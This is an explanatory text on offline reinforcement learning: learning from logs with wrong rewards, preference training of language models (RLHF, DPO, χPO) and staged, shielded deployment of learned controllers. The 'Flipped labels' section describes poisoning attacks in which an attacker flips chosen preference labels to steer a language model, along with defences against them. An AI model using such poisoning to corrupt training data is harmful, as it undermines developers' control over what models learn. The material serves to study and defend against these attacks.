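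This depends on how the log records a fall. If a fall ended the episode, with no further reward, falling would be worth only −0.5 and the learner with reversed rewards would choose it. Li and colleagues removed these final records from the Hopper and Walker2d logs before training on wrong rewards, so the result doesn't show that reversed rewards are harmless in every log.

The effect was weak or absent elsewhere. On HalfCheetah, where all episodes have the same length, training with the wrong rewards mostly gave policies no better than a clone. Learning from logs that mixed many policies also required the true rewards, because a policy can stay within such data in many ways, some of them poor. The effect also depended on the method, and CQL with wrong rewards failed almost completely on Walker2d.

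If the log contains only safe behaviour, a sufficiently pessimistic learner tends to stay safe even when the rewards are wrong. Li and colleagues tested this on a set of safety tasks by deleting every unsafe record and then training two ordinary offline methods. The results were comparable with those of specialised safe methods, except on one group of tasks where the policies still behaved unsafely. This protection does not extend to false states, actions or next states. These errors change which behaviour is treated as familiar, so pessimism may keep the learner close to the wrong behaviour.

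The result also suggests that the reward may not be determining what the policy learns. A good score on Hopper could come largely from the way episodes end in the log, rather than from the method's ability to maximise return. The bias in a log can also conflict with what the developer wants. If a hospital's records come mostly from doctors who undertreated some group of patients, a pessimistic learner will tend to keep undertreating them, and Li and colleagues caution that changing the rewards can't easily correct such a bias. Wider coverage gives a correct reward more influence over the policy, but it also increases the harm from a wrong one.

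Li and colleagues recommend retraining each method on zero, random and reversed rewards and comparing the returns. Their score for this comparison is J*/(J* − J), where J* is the best achievable return and J is the lowest return from the three wrong rewards. If J* is 100, a J of 20 gives a score of 1.25 and a J of 95 gives a score of 20. A high score means that training on the data produces good behaviour almost regardless of the reward.

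Measuring those returns requires a simulator or live trials. With only a log, a developer can train the extra policies and count how often they choose the same actions as the original policy in the recorded states. If reversing the reward hardly changes the policy's choices, correcting errors in the rewards probably won't change them much either. The developer should then look instead at which episodes the log includes.

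## Fixed preference data and language models

Developers can't directly measure how good a chatbot's answer is, so they record which of two answers to the same prompt people prefer. Training on a fixed set of these comparisons is a simple form of offline reinforcement learning, in which the prompt is the state and the whole answer is the action. The episode ends after that one action, so no values pass back from later states. The behaviour policy is whichever model wrote the answers. This is usually the language model as it was before this training, called the reference model.

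### From comparisons to a penalized reward

The log records which answer people preferred, but no rewards. Most methods therefore assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which every answer y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and people prefer answer a to answer b with probability σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

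Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first fits a reward model to the comparisons. It then trains the language model π to maximise

average r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the reference model and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is the average of ln(π/π_ref) over the new model's answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty keeps the model near the answers for which the reward model is accurate and keeps its answers varied. The first purpose is the same as that of BCQ's batch constraint, although a penalty discourages unfamiliar answers rather than forbidding them.

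### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from the same objective but needs no separate reward model and generates no new answers during training. The derivation has four steps:

1. For a given reward function, the best policy is π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Any other policy scores lower by β times its KL divergence from this one.
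2. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β ln Z(x).
3. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. The probability that people prefer a to b is σ(m), with m = β ln(π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)) − β ln(π(b|x)/π_ref(b|x)).
4. Training chooses the policy that makes the recorded preferences most likely, by minimising the average of −ln σ(m), with a as the preferred answer.

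In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as effective as RLHF for summarisation, dialogue and controlling sentiment.

The two methods are equivalent only if the reward implied by the policy is right for every possible answer, and the log can't ensure that. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers and the log compares only A with B:

| | A | B | C |
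|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Policy 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Policy 2 | 2% | 1% | 97% |

Both policies favour A over B by two to one, so they have the same DPO loss. But policy 2 nearly always gives an answer that isn't in the preference data.

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves that DPO can fail when the reference model doesn't cover every answer. The policy's KL divergence from the reference model can then be infinite, even if the implied reward is accurate on average over the reference model's answers. DPO therefore needs good coverage of all policies. RLHF measures the KL divergence on answers from the model in training, so with a bounded reward model it needs coverage only of policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model.

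Researchers have often seen DPO lower the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected answers, as policy 2 does. Song and colleagues point out that this can be useful if the network correctly infers that some unlogged answer is better than both, but the training loss does not indicate whether that inference is correct.

### How over-optimization happens

Over-optimization means that training keeps raising the estimated quality of answers while their real quality stalls or falls. It comes from extrapolation error when the learned reward scores answers that the comparisons don't cover.

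Suppose the reference model gives a certain answer 0.1% of the time. A log of 100 comparisons contains 200 answers and has an 82% chance of not including this one. Suppose also that the reward model wrongly scores it 1 point higher than the alternatives. Raising its probability from 0.001 to 0.5 adds 0.5 × ln 500, or about 3.1, to the KL divergence, and lowering the probabilities of the other answers subtracts about 0.3. With β at 0.1, the penalty is about 0.3 and the estimated gain is 0.5, so the change looks worthwhile.

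The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio π/π_ref instead of its logarithm. (A common definition subtracts 1 and halves the result, which matters little for a penalty.) The same move now adds 0.5 × 500 = 250 to the average, so with the same β, the penalty is 25, far more than the gain.

A developer could also make the KL method more cautious by raising β, but this limits justified changes too. The next table adds a case in which the reference model gives a good answer half the time, and there is reliable evidence in the log that this answer's reward is 1 higher than the alternative's. The table lists each answer's share under the policy that maximises the penalized reward.

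| | Reference | KL, β = 0.1 | KL, β = 0.56 | Chi-squared, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare answer, wrongly rated 1 better | 0.1% | 96% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Common answer, really 1 better | 50% | Nearly 100% | 86% | 100% |

With β at 0.56, the KL penalty limits the rare answer as much as the chi-squared penalty does, but it also keeps the model from fully adopting an improvement that the data supports.

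### The chi-squared method and its guarantee

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) turned this penalty into a practical method, χPO, in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. The method changes one line of DPO, replacing ln(π/π_ref) in the margin m with π/π_ref + ln(π/π_ref), and clips extreme margins. The logarithm has to stay because a pure chi-squared penalty can set some probabilities to exactly zero, which makes the rearrangement in step 2 fail.

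The chi-squared divergence suits this purpose because it limits how much the reward model's errors can grow when the policy changes. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error over the reference model's answers, and let C be the average of π/π_ref over the new policy's answers. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the mean absolute error over the new policy's answers is at most √(C · ε²). If ε is 0.1, this bound is 0.14 for a policy with C = 2 and 1.6 for one with C = 250, so penalizing C is a form of pessimism.

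For any policy chosen for comparison, and with a suitable β, χPO's average reward falls short of that policy's by at most, up to a constant,

V · e^(2R) · √( C · ln(M/δ) / n )

C is now the coefficient of the comparison policy, an averaged form of single-policy concentrability. The log has n comparisons, rewards lie between 0 and R, M is the number of candidate policies, V limits the differences between implied rewards, and δ is the accepted chance of error. Poor coverage of other policies doesn't affect the bound.

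The factor e^(2R) is about 7.4 for R = 1 and 22,000 for R = 5, which makes the formula unsuitable for certifying a particular model. The best β depends on C, which the developer doesn't know, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose β from the data. A β chosen without knowing C still gives a guarantee, but that guarantee depends on C instead of √C.

The proof also assumes the Bradley-Terry model, which rules out cycles in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Without this assumption, Huang and colleagues prove that no offline method can have a guarantee that relies only on the data covering one good policy, however many comparisons the data include.

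They tested χPO on summarising posts with a model of about a billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of comparisons with a baseline that each method won, as judged by GPT-4o and averaged over three runs:

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
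| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

At the usual setting, in the first row, the difference is within the margin of error. A badly chosen β or too much training does far less damage to χPO, which matters to a developer who can't easily measure real quality. χPO still lost more than eight points after four passes at the higher β. The experiments cover one task with a small model, and Huang and colleagues call them preliminary.

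Later theory suggests that the KL penalty can work if the method adds pessimism by explicitly lowering uncertain reward estimates. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) proves that such a method needs data covering only one policy. Developers can also apply the chi-squared penalty without retraining the model. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) applies it when choosing among sampled answers, so that an answer's probability rises linearly with its estimated reward rather than exponentially.

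### Fresh answers and fresh labels

Exploration is usually less dangerous for language models than in a hospital or an industrial plant, because a rater can reject a bad answer before anyone acts on it. The main obstacles are cost and delay. Papers use "online" to mean either generating new answers during training or collecting new human preferences about them.

The 2024 result on RLHF and DPO concerns only newly generated answers, since both methods learn from the same fixed comparisons. Song and colleagues used it to design HyPO, which adds to DPO a KL penalty measured on newly generated answers and needs no new labels. On a summarising task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO had a win rate of 50.5% and DPO 44.4%, with GPT-4 as the judge. The KL divergence from the reference model was 49 for HyPO and 69 for DPO. In a test of general conversation, DPO lowered the original model's score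 from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it nearly unchanged at 8.09.

Fresh labels can help more, because they correct the estimates. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) derives how many comparisons a learner needs to reduce the error in the policy's parameters to ε. A learner with comparisons of only the reference model's answers needs on the order of C/ε² in the worst case, where C is a related measure of coverage. If the learner collects new comparisons from the updated model in each round, about C · ln(1/ε) are enough. For ε = 0.01, that is 10,000 C versus 4.6 C, ignoring constants. Each round brings the model closer to the target, so comparisons of its answers become more informative.

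The first round still needs a batch of order C, so it requires more data when initial coverage is poor. The proof also assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and that policies have a simple linear form. However, the online version did perform better in experiments by Kim and colleagues on practical tasks.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, describes a program that updates a 9-billion-parameter model after every 64 comparisons and uses uncertainty about rewards to choose which answers to compare. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched offline RLHF with 200,000. The paper's figure of a 1,000-fold gain is an extrapolation to a million labels. A reward model based on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro both simulated the raters and judged the results, so the experiment didn't test whether the result holds with human raters.

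Online training does not remove over-optimization either. Asghari and colleagues found that the performance of earlier online methods collapsed after enough batches, and they had to change the update rule to prevent it. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) cites experiments in which both online and offline methods over-optimized, and suggests that offline methods are more susceptible because their regularization is poorly suited to old data.

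### Choosing which comparisons to request

As *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues, a fixed preference log shifts the problem of exploration to whoever collects the data rather than removing it. Developers with a limited budget for labels can therefore gain from choosing the comparisons carefully.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical overview, explains that a comparison gives the most information about the reward model when the two answers differ greatly in their features and the outcome is uncertain. In the Bradley-Terry model, the information is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the first answer wins. This factor is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 99%, so a comparison at 50% gives about 25 times as much information for the same difference in features.

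Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, instead favour pairs with a large predicted gap in quality. The two rules can conflict, because a large gap makes the outcome more predictable. The first improves the reward estimate, while the second produces clear examples for training the language model. Melikidze and colleagues report that their method matches or beats fixed selection while using as little as one-sixth of the labels.

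*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tested one selection strategy for online DPO, on two datasets and models of up to 7 billion parameters, and found little or no benefit over random selection. The result is too narrow to refute the gains from other strategies, but it makes random selection a necessary baseline.

Choosing which comparisons to label can also help with control tasks, where raters can judge recorded episodes without new trials on the machine. In *OPRIDE*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) fit several value functions to the labels collected so far, then ask raters to compare the two episodes whose difference in value varies most across the functions. If one function values episodes A and B at 8 and 5 and another at 4 and 6, a label would show which function ranks the pair wrongly. If the second gave 4 and 1, both would put A ahead by 3, and the label would add little. The method, which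 also uses pessimism about uncertain values, did well on simulated robot-arm tasks with as few as ten labels. The choice is still limited to episodes already in the log.

### Flipped labels

A preference label has two possible values, so the simplest corruption is a flip, which can happen when a rater clicks the wrong button or an attacker edits the file. DPO is vulnerable to flips on pairs the model has already learned. The slope of its loss with respect to the margin m is −σ(−m) for a correct label and +σ(m) for a flipped one. If the model is 95% sure of a preference (m = 3), the slope is about 20 times as steep for a flipped label as for a correct one.

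The two slopes always differ by 1. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) proves the corresponding result for policies whose log-probabilities are linear in the features, up to a constant for each prompt. For these policies, flipping a preference label shifts the gradient by an amount that stays the same throughout training. The shift is larger for pairs whose features differ more, so an attacker who chooses pairs carefully can do more harm than the same number of random errors.

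A developer who knows how often preference labels are randomly flipped can correct for it. If people prefer an answer 90% of the time and 10% of labels are flipped, the answer will be preferred in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the logged comparisons, and reversing the calculation recovers the 90%. Earlier corrections such as cDPO use one flip rate for all comparisons, but *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) argues that the rate varies between them. Suppose the rate is 20% for difficult medical answers and 2% for simple ones, and the true preference is 90% for both. Correcting with the average rate of 11% gives an estimate of 81% for the difficult answers and 99% for the simple ones. The paper's loss estimates a separate rate for each comparison.

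*CompassDPO* (2026) tested several methods on safety preferences with up to 30% of the labels flipped at random. Every method got worse as the error rate rose. Ordinary DPO was highly sensitive to the errors. cDPO and a similar correction, rDPO, slowed the decline but still did noticeably worse at the higher rates. The paper's own method, which limits updates that conflict with the current margins or depend on a few extreme pairs, did best at every rate. Because the errors were random, these results are only weak evidence about how the methods would handle a deliberate attack.

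*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) addresses targeted flips. One version of its method removes the K pairs with the greatest influence on training, and another keeps them but gives them less weight. The developer has to choose K without knowing how many labels the attacker changed, much as the earlier robust methods needed a limit on the fraction of corrupted data. As with extreme rewards, a person should check the most influential pairs before the program discards them, because one may be the only comparison in which a doctor rejected a fluent but dangerous answer.

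## Putting the policy into use in stages

A new policy usually replaces something that already works, such as a conventional controller or a team of operators. Developers can limit the damage from the new policy's mistakes by keeping the old behaviour wherever the data doesn't justify a change. They can also set explicit safety limits and hand over control gradually.

### Changing only what the data supports

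*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) proposed a method called SPIBB. The baseline is the policy already in use, which normally also produced the log. SPIBB counts the records of each action in each state. If the count is below a threshold, the new policy must take that action with the same probability as the baseline. The remaining probability goes to whichever of the other actions has the highest estimated value.

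Suppose a valve has three settings and the threshold is 20:

| Setting | Records | Baseline probability | Estimated value | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 150 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Alternative | 30 | 0.15 | 1.4 | 0.95 |
| Rare | 4 | 0.05 | 3.0 | 0.05 |

The rare setting has too few records, so it keeps its baseline probability of 0.05, and the alternative gets the remaining 0.95. Ordinary Q-learning would choose the rare setting every time. If that setting is really worth −5 and the other two estimates are right, Q-learning's policy has an expected value of −5, compared with 0.76 for the baseline and 1.08 for the SPIBB policy. The SPIBB policy gains 0.32 over the baseline by moving 0.80 of the probability from an action worth 1.0 to one worth 1.4, so the gain doesn't depend on the rare setting's value.

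With a threshold of 100 records, only the usual setting would have enough, so the new policy would copy the baseline. With a threshold of 3, SPIBB would behave like ordinary Q-learning. Discrete BCQ excludes actions by their relative frequency, but SPIBB uses the number of records, so with a log 100 times as large it could change how often the policy chooses the rare setting.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's return is no more than ζ below the baseline's, where

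ζ = (4V/(1 − γ)) · √( (2/N) · ln(2SA · 2^S/δ) ) − G

N is the threshold, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and V is the largest possible absolute return. G is the new policy's advantage over the baseline in a model fitted to the log. One of the paper's tests uses a 5 × 5 grid with four actions, where no return exceeds 1. With γ at 0.95, δ at 0.05 and a threshold of 20, the first term is about 128, far above the largest possible return, so the guarantee is uninformative. Reducing that term to 0.1 would require a threshold of about 33 million records.

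The experiments, all simulated, are therefore better evidence than the guarantee. Laroche and colleagues repeated the grid test with 100,000 random logs and measured both the overall average return and the average for the worst 1% of policies. Ordinary learning beat the baseline on average but fairly often produced catastrophic policies. A method that penalises rarely tried actions had a very good average but some catastrophic runs on small logs. SPIBB with a threshold of 20 stayed safe and came close to the best possible return on large logs. In a helicopter task with neural networks, ordinary deep Q-learning did worse than the baseline on average. SPIBB did better than the baseline on average and, with thresholds of 8 or more, in the worst 10% of runs too.

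"Safe" here only means about as good as the baseline. If the present operators trip the boiler once a month, a policy that does the same counts as safe. The method also keeps the baseline's rare but dangerous actions, so the policy in the example still chooses the setting worth −5 in 5% of cases. A variant can lower the probability of a rare action but never raise it. This variant has no guarantee, but was safer and earned more in most of the tests. When the baseline is poor, SPIBB also misses easy improvements. With small logs from a bad baseline, ordinary learning earned more and was also safe.

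### Limits on average cost

Offline safe reinforcement learning adds a second signal, called the cost, which measures harm separately from reward. The learner maximises expected return while keeping expected total cost below a limit.

A limit on average violations can still allow serious ones. Suppose each hour of dangerously low blood pressure counts as 1 violation, and the limit is an average of 0.5 per patient. If 99 patients have no such hours and one has 40, the average is 0.4 and the policy meets the limit. Discounting can also understate harm. With γ = 0.9, a violation at step 20 counts for only 0.12. A very low limit on the number of violations gives more protection. If the undiscounted average is at most 0.05 per patient, no more than 5% of patients can have any violation. But the learner can enforce this limit only on estimated violations.

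Those estimates are poor if the log contains hardly any violations. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, point out that some recorded states look safe only because someone stepped in. In the earlier braking example, a car travelling at 10 m/s needs 6.4 m to stop. If a supervisor lifts a test car moving at that speed off the track when it is 5 m from the obstacle, the log contains no collision and a learner will treat the last state as safe, even though no policy could have stopped the car in time.

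PROCO, a method from Xue and colleagues, uses a language model to turn a written description of the danger into a conservative cost function. PROCO checks this function against the log and up to 100 unsafe records, if any exist. It then generates synthetic violations in a learned dynamics model and uses them to identify states from which a violation is unavoidable. Xue and colleagues report improvements of over 400% in safety performance on simulated tasks. The weak point is the dynamics model, which has to predict accidents after training on data with few or none.

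### The guardian for medical treatment

Pessimistic methods such as CQL discourage unfamiliar treatments, but a series of familiar treatments can still bring a patient into an unfamiliar condition. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) introduces OGSRL, a method meant to prevent both. OGSRL first trains a classifier, called a "guardian", to draw a tight boundary around the combinations of patient state and treatment in the log. It then trains a policy in a learned model of the patients, with limits on the expected safety costs and expected time outside the boundary.

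For sepsis patients in MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records, Yan and colleagues report a 78% reduction in estimated mortality and a 51% increase in reward compared with clinicians' decisions. These figures are estimates from past records and share the problems of earlier sepsis studies, so they don't justify expecting such an effect in patient care.

Yan and colleagues also prove that the policy stays inside the supported region with high probability, but their formula for the required number of records gives a figure that looks far too low. For a 5% chance of error and a margin of 0.01 between two of its settings, the formula gives 13 records, while Hoeffding's inequality in its usual form gives about 15,000. The experiments also used simpler classifiers than the one in the proof.

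### Shields built from data

A shield is a rule that removes dangerous actions before the policy chooses. Building one normally requires an accurate model of the system. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build it from a log instead:

1. Estimate from the log how often each next state follows each action, with a margin of error that shrinks as the number of records grows.
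2. Specify which states are unsafe and which are targets.
3. For each action, assume the least favourable probabilities within the margins. Calculate the chance of reaching a target without entering an unsafe state first, if the policy acts as safely as possible afterwards.
4. Forbid the action if the remaining risk exceeds a limit θ.

The margin is √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) for n records. With δ at 0.001 for each transition, it is about 0.19 for 100 records and 0.02 for 10,000. An action that never failed in 100 trials may still have a worst-case risk of nearly 20%, so a strict limit would forbid it.

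Galesloot and colleagues combine the shield with SPIBB and also apply the shield to the baseline. If the shield forbids the rare valve setting in the earlier example, the new policy takes the alternative every time. SPIBB then no longer depends on a safe baseline, but the developer must know which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible. Every state must also have at least one action that meets the limit. When a state had none, the program allowed the least risky actions, and the guarantee doesn't cover those states.

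The limit applies to each decision separately and does not count risks already taken. Suppose θ is 2%, and an action earns some reward but causes an accident 1% of the time and otherwise changes nothing. The shield allows this action at every step, as long as a safe way to the target remains. A policy that takes this action 100 times has a 63% chance of an accident. Developers should therefore also calculate the risk of the finished policy over a whole episode.

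The tests used four simulated problems, the largest with about 118,000 states, and 1,000 runs of each experiment. Shielding helped most when the logs were small. In a simplified Pacman game, the worst 1% of shielded runs did better on average than the typical unshielded run, whatever the size of the log. On a slippery grid with holes, shielded policies learned from small logs avoided the holes but never reached the goal. More data sometimes lowered the return of the shielded baseline, because the margins narrowed and more actions, including some poor ones, passed a fixed limit.

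### Correcting actions at run time

With a shield, the policy chooses among the permitted actions. Another safeguard adjusts the chosen action just before it reaches the machine. In *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025) train a separate network to estimate the cost of an action in the current state. In any given state, the estimated cost is by design a convex function of the action, so a program that keeps moving the action towards lower cost can't get stuck in a false minimum.

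The policy's actions can be corrected without retraining it. Suppose the estimated cost of a valve opening a is (a − 0.6)² and the policy outputs 0.8. The slope there is 0.4, and subtracting a quarter of it changes the action to 0.7. Repeating the correction with the slope at 0.7 gives 0.65.

Durkin and colleagues tested this on a simulated polymerisation reactor, which must start up and switch between product grades without becoming unstable. The logs came from conventional controllers with randomly chosen settings. Policies from behaviour cloning and IQL tended to settle slightly away from the target, and performed worse close to it. With the correction, offline learning could outperform the conventional controllers, and the reactor stayed stable in all three scenarios. But convexity only guarantees that the program can find the lowest point of the estimated cost. If the log is misleading,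 that point may be in the wrong place, so the valve still needs hard limits.

### From silent running to wider use

All these safeguards rely on data or on people's knowledge of the system, and either can be wrong, so developers need to introduce the policy to the real system gradually.

In silent running, also called shadow mode, the policy receives live measurements and records what it would do, while the existing controller keeps operating the system. This reveals practical faults, such as a sensor that reports in the wrong units or a decision that arrives too late. Engineers can also review the cases where the policy and the controller disagree, which would number about 36 a month if they differed in 5% of hours. However, silent running can't show what the policy's actions would have caused or test the policy in the states that would have followed, so a policy can run silently for a year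 without a problem and still fail on its first day in control.

The next stage gives the policy limited control. Engineers might let it move a temperature setting at most half a degree from the old controller's choice, or let it run one cooling unit out of ten. They can switch between the two on randomly chosen days so that the weather doesn't systematically favour either.

The old controller should be ready to take over if a measurement leaves its normal range, the policy stops responding, or the shield intervenes unusually often. It has to take over while it can still recover. A handover 5 m from the obstacle is too late for the car that needs 6.4 m to stop. Staff should also rehearse the handover, because people who have watched a policy work for months may be out of practice.

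Developers should write the stopping rules before the trial starts. A single severe event should end the trial. Detecting a gradual fall in return requires a statistical rule, and frequent checks can cause false alarms. If each daily check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one in 30 days is 79%. Dividing the 5% by 30 keeps the total chance below 5%, but a real decline takes longer to detect. Developers need the same correction if they want to stop early because the policy looks better.

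Each stage must also last longer than the delay before harm becomes visible. Laroche and colleagues note that the results of a clinical test or a change in crop management may take years to appear. They add that developers often can't quickly update a policy that runs on many separate devices, which is another reason to increase the number of devices in steps. Suppose a fault has a 0.1% chance of affecting each device on any given day. A 30-day trial would have a 26% chance of revealing it with ten devices and a 95% chance with 100.

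Developers can then add the new records to the log and use the new policy as the baseline for another round of SPIBB. Small permitted losses may add up, though. If each policy is 2% worse than the one before, the tenth is 18% worse than the original controller, so developers should keep comparing new policies with the original.

### Why performance can drop when live learning starts

Once a policy is in use, developers may let it keep learning from live experience. Its return often falls at first, because exploration itself lowers return somewhat and the policy may reach states that the log didn't cover.

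Pessimism can also cause a drop. Suppose the policy's usual action is worth 10, but CQL has lowered its estimated value to 2. While exploring, the program tries another action worth 5, and live data soon corrects that action's estimate to 5. If the estimate for the usual action is still 2, the program switches to the worse action and its return halves.

Cal-QL (calibrated Q-learning), which Nakamoto and colleagues introduced in 2023, changes CQL's penalty so that it no longer pushes value estimates below the values of a reference policy, usually the behaviour policy. If the behaviour policy earns 6 in this state, the estimate for the usual action should stay at about 6 or higher, so the action worth 5 no longer looks better. An action worth 8 could still replace the usual one for a while.

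Live learning is still unpredictable after calibration. Bozkurt and colleagues continued training policies from Cal-QL and ReBRAC on a simulated swimming robot, and some stalled or got worse after improving at first. They therefore recommend preparing several candidates and deciding during live learning which one to train next. Their program fits a straight line to each candidate's recent returns and extrapolates it, allowing for uncertainty. It then trains the candidate that seems most likely to beat the best policy found so far.

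They tested this with 16 candidates per task and a million live steps, a fifth of which went on measuring returns. In the table, 0 is the return of random actions and 100 is the best return that any candidate could have reached:

| Strategy | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random candidate, no live learning | 16.3 |
| Best candidate, no live learning | 28.6 |
| Live learning for one random candidate | 64.3 |
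| Live learning divided equally among all | 63.1 |
| Active selection | 82.3 |

The tasks were all simulated, and many candidates were very weak to begin with. In the mazes, the candidates did worse on average than random actions. A well-trained policy would have less room to improve. The score also depends only on the final policy, so a disastrous episode along the way doesn't lower it. Since the program starts by running every candidate, a hospital or plant couldn't use it without a shield or a similar safeguard.

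*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield for this situation. It uses sampled transitions to estimate a range of possible systems, then allows exactly those policies that are safe for every system in the range. Under the paper's assumptions, this keeps the real system safe with high confidence during and after learning.

If the system has changed since the log was recorded, old data can also bias live learning. Zhang and Sinclair, whose algorithm ignores old data when it is unreliable, find that better coverage makes up for a proportionally larger change. Their analysis also suggests that, when live learning will follow, the offline stage should use the data efficiently rather than enforce pessimism. That makes sense if early mistakes do little harm, but pessimism is still worthwhile, despite its drawbacks, where the first live policy must already be safe.

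### Two policies in real use

Most evidence so far comes from simulators or old records, but a few groups have reported results from real operation. Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy on a limited log from a data centre and let it control the air-cooling units in a working server room. They had no reliable simulator, so they built known physical structure into the model of the room. In about 2,000 hours of experiments, the policy reduced cooling energy by 14–21% without violating any safety or operating limit.

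Cooling typically uses 30–40% of a data centre's energy, so this would save about 4–8% of the total. The safety record is encouraging but short. Even if the policy was in control for all 2,000 hours and the hours were independent, the results would still be consistent with about one violation a month.

In November 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence presented RECAP, which alternates between deployment and offline retraining. The policy first learns from demonstrations. Robots then attempt the tasks, and people take over to correct some of the mistakes. A value network learns to predict how close the robot is to finishing successfully, and its predictions are used to label each action as better or worse than expected. The policy trains on all the records with these labels as an extra input. When it controls a robot, it always receives the "better" label. This is similar to giving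 a Decision Transformer a high target return, but the label is based on how each action compares with what was likely from that state.

According to the company, RECAP more than doubled hourly completions on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption. Each round runs a new policy on real robots, so RECAP still involves live exploration. The company can accept this because a failed attempt at folding a shirt does little harm and a person can step in.
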